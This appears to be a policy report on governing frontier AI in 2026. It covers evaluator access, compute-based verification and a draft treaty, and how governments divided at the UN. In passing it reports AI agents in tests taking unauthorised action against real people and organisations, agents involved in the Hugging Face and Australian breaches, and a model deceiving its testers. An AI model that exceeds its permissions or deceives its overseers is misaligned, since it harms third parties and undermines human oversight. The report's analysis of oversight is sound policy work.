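Evaluators who rely on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. METR takes no payment for the Anthropic tests, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still needs the company's permission to test the next model. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could redact METR's longer assessment, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether they mattered to the findings. The Anthropic arrangement is much better because readers at least know that something is missing. Public institutes depend less on any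 single company, although the dispute over AISI's access shows that they may depend on a foreign government.

The short time allowed for testing is another weakness. Ten business days may be enough to run a prepared set of tasks, but probably not to investigate an unexpected result thoroughly. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks in that time and said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A developer could give evaluators more time by sharing early versions of a model, but training after the evaluation might change the model.

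Developers also fear leaks. Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including theft of a model, stolen login details and testers who keep their access after the work ends. They recommend limiting each tester's access to what the task requires and ending it on a fixed date. Google supported their project and developers took part in its workshops, so industry views may have influenced it, but the risks are real. Evaluators can reduce them by working on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI, although this gives the company more control over the work.

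Tests can also cause harm. AISI gives some models open internet access and switches off certain safety filters to find out what they can do. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A law that required more testing would therefore need safety rules for the testers.

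A pre-release test may come too late, which is its most serious limitation. Developers use their strongest models internally long before they sell them, and some models never reach customers. The models behind the Australian breach and most of the Hugging Face attack were unreleased, so a 30-day review before launch would not have prevented either incident.

Regular reviews of a company could cover the stages before a model's release, as METR's 11-week study partly did. The Paris signatories recognised that danger can arise before release, since developers promised that they would be able to shut down models during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation but did not say at what stage, so a company could keep that promise without letting outsiders test a model it uses only internally.

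## Verifying compliance through computing power and inspection

In September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, leaders asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could, among other things, "enable verification". The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland does not specify what the institution would check or what access its staff would have. The argument for verification comes from nuclear diplomacy. *AI needs trust*, a commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute published a week after the Call, applies this argument to AI and predicts that arms control will fail if nobody can check the commitments.

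Researchers have gone into far more detail about how to check compliance. Most start with computing power, because inspectors can only test the behaviour of models they know about.

### Why computing power

Building a frontier model takes chips, electricity, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, says chips are the easiest of these to account for. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space. AI chips are specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them for months.

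Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They expect this concentration to last for some years, although China is developing its own supply chain.

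The chips also need large buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common yardstick, draws about 10 megawatts continuously. Its cooling equipment is big enough to stand out in satellite images.

### From counting chips to estimating a training run

The compute that goes into a training run is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

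An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If a company has 10,000 such chips and uses 40% of their capacity, the chips perform 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. At that rate they need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four would ban training above a set amount of compute, and the highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest.

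| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | Time on 10,000 chips at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Lowest proposed ban | 2.9 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU presumption of systemic risk | 29 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Definition of a frontier model in California and New York | 289 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Highest proposed ban | About 8 years |

With 100,000 chips, each time would be a tenth as long.

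Suppose an inspector counts 10,000 chips at a site and finds the same chips there 90 days later. Even at full capacity, they could have performed only about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The inspector can therefore rule out a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on those chips alone during that period, but not one of 10<sup>25</sup>. This assumes that everyone counts operations the same way. Many chips run about twice as fast when they calculate with less precise numbers, so an agreement would have to specify how to count operations.

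The count does not show whether the chips were used to train one model, train twenty or answer customers' questions. It also does not show whether other sites contributed to the same training run, or how capable the resulting model is. It would reveal little about events like the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents were taking a test.

Inspectors can narrow the range through what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. The data centre records what its chips did, inspectors check the record, and both sides see whether the chip-hours left unaccounted for are enough for a violation. In the example, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 21 million of those hours, the remaining 600,000 would allow about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at 40%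 use. That is far too few for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> but almost enough for one of 10<sup>24</sup>, so a lower limit requires more complete accounts.

### Methods of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to expose a violation on its own. All six depend on companies and states first declaring what they own and how they use it, so the table also includes registries, declarations and inspections.

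| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips that have gone missing or changed hands | Owners, quantities and locations | Possible now for new chips; harder for existing ones |
| Data-centre declarations | Sites or uses that do not match other evidence | The company's capacity and priorities | Site lists possible now; audits of use are a recent proposal |
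| On-site inspection | Missing, extra or moved chips | Equipment and layout | Possible now, but labour-intensive |
| On-chip or network measurement | Undeclared work on known chips | Very little if the devices are secure; possibly code and data if not | Mostly needs years of research |
| Checks of training records | False accounts of how a company made a model | Code, data and model weights, unless the checks are sealed off | Important technical problems unsolved |
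| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff disclose | Possible soon; reliability unknown |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Possibly far more than the agreement requires | In use, but only some states are good at it |

**Registries.** Inspectors could track a random sample of registered chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends that international tracking begin soon because it will get harder over time.

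A registry reveals where a country's computing power is, information that would be useful to military planners. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear bases were.

American export controls could provide some practice in verifying AI agreements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks on where exported chips end up, who uses them and for what, partly as a test for later agreements. It rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established, but audits of the computing capacity cloud companies provide to customers as novel. A treaty would be harder to apply, because the United States can make buyers of its chips accept checks as a condition of sale, but under a treaty it would have to accept checks on its own chips too.

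A declaration can cover the site alone or also how its chips are used. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for companies to report regularly how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a company log in which each entry records the chip-hours and details such as the type of work, the user and the model. In the paper's example of a slowdown, the share of compute used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%.

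Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error would still be large for a big developer. With a million H100s, it would equal the output of 60,000 chips, which could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 48 days at 40% utilization.

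Inspectors can use existing technology to count chips, install cameras and confirm that machines are switched off. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. Inspectors can examine a data centre's equipment without needing to see any code, but this also means they can't tell what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable today but notes that they cannot provide continuous monitoring.

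Some AI chips already have security features that could produce a signed record of what they computed. The features would give the clearest view of a chip's activity, but individual researchers with small budgets have broken such features in leading companies' products. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion. Separate measuring devices could be fitted to existing chips, though precise measurement might require one for every chip.

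Two simpler ideas do not involve the chips' internal workings. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can still answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a larger training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes measuring traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, to produce evidence of how its chips are used. The method does not cover undeclared chips.

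Britain's AI Security Institute has tried one part of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. They used chip security features to run safety tests confidentially. All the partners wanted the pilot to work, so it provides little evidence of how the technology would hold up against a state that was trying to cheat.

A company can declare a model's training records, including its code, data and intermediate versions, and inspectors can rerun random parts of the training to check that the results roughly match. Because these records include a developer's most valuable secrets, Baker and colleagues propose running the checks in a small, jointly guarded computing centre, where inspectors would control the chips and the company would control what information left the building. A company could still fake its records, and the tests for detecting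 fakes are incomplete.

The paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. A company or government hiding a project of that size would have to trust many people. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and limiting them to agreed questions would protect unrelated secrets. But a violator could use a small, carefully chosen team, which could shrink further as AI does more of the work.

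States can use their intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that identified data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They warn that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power that 100 H100s need, so searching for small sites would take a very long time.

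Many states have no such capability. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. This would work only while neither had a reason to overlook the other's violations.

David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes from this research in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better measuring tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

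### A draft treaty with inspectors

Most of this research leaves open who would run the system. An early survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), left the design of institutions to later work, as did Koopmanschap and Barten in 2026. The exception is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and want to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades. No government has proposed anything close to this, but many of the checks in the draft could also work in a milder agreement.

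| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
| Permitted training with more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Free |
| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

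The limits are very strict. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was trained with nearly 40 times the compute at which the ban on new models would begin. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and because a given amount of compute produces a better model each year.

By one estimate, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. On the same assumptions, they would reach 10<sup>23</sup> in about ten weeks. A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could therefore break the limit on further training of existing models, and detecting the violation would depend on sales records, intelligence or whistleblowers.

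States would have 120 days to register all larger groups of chips and bring them into declared facilities. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. If inspectors could not establish what the chips in a facility were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would coordinate the checks. An Executive Council would oversee it, with the United States and China as the only initial members. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve a monitored training run in writing at the site before it could start. A French company would therefore need permission from the United States and China to train a medium-sized model in France.

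A state that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council could order the inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it, and the state under suspicion has no vote. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by letting the two powers run their own intelligence efforts, but those would not give inspectors a right to enter.

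The paper acknowledges that there is currently no political will for the treaty and proposes building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. It also acknowledges that a government could abuse its powers to centralise chips and track researchers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous.

### How far the comparison with nuclear safeguards goes

The usual model for such a system is the safeguards that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare their material, and the agency compares these declarations with evidence from inspectors, cameras, seals, environmental samples and satellite images. Scher and colleagues cite agency figures of more than 700 declared facilities, over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

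Several of these practices would suit AI. A chip registry resembles an account of nuclear material, and cameras could show whether anyone had removed chips from a data hall. The IAEA also checks the design of nuclear plants during construction to rule out hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same with data centres.

The comparison is weaker on what inspectors can measure. Bomb-grade uranium is physically different from power-station uranium, and inspectors can detect excessive enrichment from a surface sample. A chip that has trained a banned model looks the same as one that has served customers. Plutonium theft shows up as a shortfall in the accounts, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original.

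Nuclear thresholds are also more stable than compute thresholds. For decades, the IAEA has used 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for a first bomb. The compute needed for a dangerous model falls every year, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller quantities.

The biggest difference from nuclear safeguards is which countries would be inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to the IAEA, but the agency does not inspect their weapons programmes. An AI agreement would have to begin with these two countries, since most frontier developers are there.

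American and Soviet arms control is therefore a closer precedent in some ways. The two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections under the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stationed outside certain former missile factories could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles as they left. The missiles were too large to leave unnoticed. Inspectors posted outside a data centre could similarly stop a truckload of chips, but they could not examine the software.

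The nuclear test ban shows how disagreement over inspections can narrow a treaty. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many on-site inspections a ban on all tests should allow each year. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow offered no more than three. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. An AI agreement might likewise cover only very large training runs at known sites.

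Baker and colleagues note that even the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and that it refers serious cases to the UN Security Council because it cannot punish a state itself. An AI institution would probably have the same two weaknesses.

### Objections and replies

More efficient training is the most serious problem for any compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips take 289 days to train a model. The same chips could train an equally capable model in 96 days a year later, 32 days after two years and 11 days after three. Regulators could lower the threshold, but then they would have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of the system to fail.

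Baker and colleagues reply that verification can't hold back a particular ability forever, but it can cover the newest and largest models, which gives governments time to prepare defences before others can build equivalent models cheaply. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review training on monitored chips for new methods, since violators with a small secret site would still want to use large declared sites. But a research ban would be much harder to check than a limit on chips, because a few people can work on an idea with ordinary computers, so the more modest reply from Baker and colleagues is more convincing.

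Distributed training leaves another gap in verification because developers can spread a training run over several smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so they recommend tracking chips rather than looking for large buildings. Limiting the connections between sites would also help where inspectors have access. However, inspectors would have to monitor many more sites, including some that pose no danger by themselves.

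Developers improve models after the main training run with further training, better tools and more computing time for each answer. The draft treaty's separate limit for existing models covers only the further training. Inspectors could also monitor what deployed models do, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers automatically screening users' prompts and models' answers for banned research. This would catch uses that a chip count misses, but screening the private conversations of millions of people would be disproportionate for an ordinary safety agreement.

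Open-weight models are even harder to deal with because nobody can recall them after release. Scher and colleagues concede that people will keep using models already released, and aim only to prevent large-scale further training of them. For future models, an agreement would have to require checks before release. Authorities could use compute records to detect a large model that a company had trained but not yet declared, and ask for tests before the weights were distributed.

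Governments will also suspect inspectors of spying. A developer's model weights and training methods are valuable, and a measuring device in a data centre could be built to steal or sabotage them. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple common design, examine the devices and restrict what information the devices can send out. The host country could also escort inspectors at all times, as is done in nuclear arms control. These precautions are probably enough for counting chips.

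Checks on training records depend on secure equipment that does not yet exist at the necessary standard. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would also pass everything it received to the United States and China without filtering, so other countries would have to trust both powers with whatever their own companies had disclosed.

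## Where governments disagree

Governments on all sides of the debate want people to stay in control of AI, but they disagree about who should have the power to ensure it. Incident reports, model tests and inspections all depend on someone having that power. Governments also disagree about whether developers should face legal duties, which forum should write the rules, and which countries should see the results.

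### International or national authority

Governments set out their main positions at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. Britain had convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Center on International Cooperation notes that the 2026 meeting was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control.

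**France** convened and chaired the meeting. It argued that AI falls within the Council's remit of international peace and security because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot added that AI's abilities should not grow faster than people's capacity to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, Xinhua reports.

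**Britain** also wanted common rules but planned to pursue them through the G20. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband wanted a single set of global standards. He based his argument on what the companies had told the Council, saying their leaders were warning "in stark terms that it cannot be left to them" to prevent a disaster.

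**The United States** rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits instead.

Practical arguments support the American position. The US government has legal power over most frontier developers and can use it within days, as it did in June when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A new international body would take years to set up, and its inspectors might pass American secrets to rival states. Voters could also punish an American government, but not an international official, for a bad decision about AI.

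**China** wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global framework with broad support and a greater say for developing countries. In a speech summarised by Xinhua, he also defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. He argued that forcing countries to take sides would split technical standards and stop systems from working together, which would endanger global security.

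This is a serious argument because incompatible standards would make it harder for one country to use another's tests or incident reports. But it also serves China's interests, because American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. Fu supported better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. In Xinhua's account, he did not propose that foreign inspectors visit Chinese data centres or that Chinese developers report to an international body.

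**Russia's** deputy ambassador agreed that people must control AI but said each state should decide on the controls for itself. He wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would let any participant block a result it disliked.

The American and Russian positions would therefore have much the same effect on monitoring. Under either, a government that suspected a foreign developer of hiding an incident would have to ask the developer's home government for help. Australia's experience with OpenAI shows the weakness of this arrangement. OpenAI told Australian officials about the breach of the Medicare statistics service almost three months late.

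The United States objects mainly to other countries having a say in how it regulates AI. At home, it has ordered a company to suspend access to its models. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces, but that description fits the speeches better than American domestic policy.

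#### What the companies asked for

Four outside speakers addressed the Council: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek and Moonshot would also give briefings, but Xinhua's report of the meeting names only these four invited speakers.

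All three executives run American companies, and all three asked for more international cooperation than their own government wanted. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records their proposals:

| Speaker | What he asked for |
|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing new threats |
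| Amodei | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to verify commitments; notice of incidents that affect global security |
| Delangue | Global standards for disclosing incidents; mandatory sharing of full agent traces |

Bengio went further and called for licensing frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before training or releasing certain models.

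Although the executives are supportive, their companies might not accept every detail. A common standard could help a large developer by replacing many national rules with one and imposing the same costs on its competitors. Amodei's suggestion to start with narrow agreements is probably the most practical, because a government can oppose AI-designed biological weapons without accepting wider authority over its companies.

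#### What the Council could do

The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, and has done so for dangerous technology. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to report to a committee on what they had done.

A similar resolution on AI could require every country with a frontier developer to collect reports of serious incidents and warn the states affected. It would leave enforcement to national governments, so it might answer part of the Russian objection. But Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto a resolution. After Kratsios's speech, the United States would probably veto anything that looked like global governance.

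### Binding rules or voluntary commitments

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess their risks and report serious incidents, and it can fine those that do not. The US federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

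The accord describes four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. It covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that the models do not break into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
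3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) discusses what appears to be the same document, calling it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, considers the commitment a step towards self-regulation that is positive in many ways, but argues that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

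The second and fourth layers address weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks in 2025 and gave most of them zero for internal audit. The accord also covers training, when several of the 2026 incidents happened.

The auditors' findings go to the company's own board. Mascellino mentions no requirement to publish them or send them to a government, and no penalty for ignoring them. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, but the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

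Companies do not all support the same approach. The table uses the EU Code's signatories as of August 2025 and the Dutch government's list for Paris.

| Company | EU Code of Practice | White House accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
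| xAI | Safety and Security Chapter only | Yes | No |
| Leading Chinese developers | No | No | No |

Meta's case shows that signatures are a poor guide to a company's duties. Meta signed the accord in Washington and refused to sign the Code in Brussels, but its strongest obligations are European because the AI Act applies to its models regardless of what it signs.

Supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that they are quicker to put in place than legislation. The White House got the accord signed about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. A short list of principles is also easier to revise when the technology changes, and companies may be more open with officials who are not planning to fine them.

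The main argument for binding rules is that companies can drop voluntary ones when they become expensive. Anthropic did this with its promise to pause, arguing that less careful rivals would carry on anyway. A law that applied to every company selling in the same market would largely remove that reason within that market. The EU has such a law, but it is still mostly untested.

China fits neither side of this argument. Its domestic rules on network incidents set binding deadlines of hours for companies, but its leading developers have signed neither the Code nor the Paris text.

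### A treaty that leaves companies to each state

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is an attempt at a binding treaty that still leaves countries some discretion. During the negotiations, the United States and several other countries wanted it to cover only public bodies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover private companies too.

Under the compromise in Article 3, each state that joins must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. It must also address the risks that other companies create, but it may choose how. It files a declaration stating whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to those companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". It can change this declaration later.

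If Norway and Japan both ratified the convention, Norway could pass a law requiring AI companies to assess how their systems affect human rights, while Japan could rely on guidance and encourage its companies to complete the OECD questionnaire. Both could be complying with the treaty, although only the Norwegian companies would have a new legal duty.

The states then report to one another. Each must describe what it has done, first within two years of joining and then at intervals. Norway's report, for example, would cover its new law and how officials supervised it, but would not have to mention that a particular developer had lost control of a model.

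The convention also has two exceptions that matter for frontier AI. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover a test agent that broke into patients' records, but probably not a model that deceived its testers without affecting anyone else.

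Britain, the EU and the United States were among the first to sign the convention, but no signatory had ratified it by the summer of 2025. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and Kratsios's speech gives little reason to expect the Trump administration to ratify it.

The convention is mainly useful as evidence of what a wide group of governments would put in a treaty: general principles, reports about their own policies, and freedom to decide how to regulate their own companies.

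### The United Nations or a smaller group

The General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. One is the scientific panel that studied the Hugging Face breach. Its members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The panel's task is to summarise research in a way that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it could describe the failures at OpenAI but not tell anyone what to do about them. Its mandate excludes military AI.

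The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly planned the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but it cannot set rules for developers or demand information from them.

The United States objected even to a UN panel of scientists. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. If the United States considers such a panel an overreach, it is unlikely to accept UN inspectors.

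The case for the UN is that it includes nearly every country. An AI agent can attack a server in any country, and a developer can move to a country that has not joined an agreement. Governments that had no part in writing the rules may also see little reason to follow them. But with nearly 200 members, the UN usually moves slowly, and its texts tend to be vague enough for rivals to support.

#### The Call for Control

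The leaders behind September's Call for Control tried to use a smaller group to prompt the UN to act. They asked UN members to consider an institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". For example, governments would have to meet if a model became able to carry out large cyberattacks without human help, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. The Call does not specify who would measure a model's capabilities or what the meeting could decide.

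The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September has leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates
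- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries in the version the Dutch government published on 22 September. The difference may come from a new signatory or from counting Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not joined the Call. The American and Chinese speeches two days later suggest why. Kratsios opposed the kind of institution that states would explore under the Call. Fu condemned "small circles" that exclude other countries. However, he was speaking about technology in general, and the countries that joined are not a Western bloc, since they include Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa. Britain and France were each planning their own text.

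#### The Paris Declaration

France's Paris Declaration of 9 November brought in several of the missing countries. The list that the Dutch government published on 10 November has nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

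Germany, Spain, Singapore and the European Commission had backed the Call but are not on this list. China, Google and Meta are also not on it. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussion, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, rightly criticised the declaration as too weak. The signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk, as Stanciuc points out, and set no penalty for companies that break their commitments. A developer could release a model that another signatory considered far too dangerous without contradicting the text.

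One defence of the declaration is that tougher terms might have kept every company from joining. A national regulator could also turn the developers' promise of shutdown mechanisms into a legal requirement, and make each company show that it can stop a running model within a set time. Until a regulator does so, the companies decide what counts as an adequate shutdown mechanism.

| Country | Position at the Security Council | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
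|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No new global governance structure | No | No |
| China | Global framework, with the UN as main channel | No | No |
| Russia | National controls; dialogue by consensus | No | No |
| France | Common rules within the UN | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | One set of global standards, through the G20 | No | Yes |

China also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. Fu told the Council that it was the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. This invitation is in some tension with his call for the UN to be the main channel, as the Paris meeting is with Barrot's. Both governments support the UN in principle while developing forums in which they have more influence.

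### Who gets the information and who benefits

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would bear little of the burden of strict reporting rules and could benefit a great deal from the warnings. This helps explain why Kenya and Moldova support an international institution and the United States does not. The explanation is incomplete, however, because Canada and the United Arab Emirates also backed the Call, even though they are home to Cohere and G42 respectively.

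Such countries also want access to the technology itself. The Call's signatories want stricter oversight that does not make access to AI's benefits more unequal, and they want every region to have expertise and trusted evaluation. Fu put it more sharply, saying that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. The United States also promises to share the benefits, but only with allies and partners, and it would decide who qualifies.

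These aims can conflict with safety rules. If a government must test a model before a hospital may use it, a country with no testers will either wait or rely on someone else's results. On 30 November, Britain offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which could shorten the wait. The countries it helped would still depend on Britain's judgement and its access to American models.

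#### Compensation for harm abroad

The Paris Declaration's government signatories recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", a point the other texts neglect. If an AI agent that an American company was testing shut down a hospital in Sierra Leone, the hospital would need to know which country's courts could hear its claim, whether it had to prove that the company had been careless, and how to get the evidence.

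The declaration answers none of these questions, but it shows one reason why information matters to people outside government. A hospital that cannot obtain the agent's logs may be unable to prove whose agent it was, even if the law on compensation is generous.

#### Open-weight models

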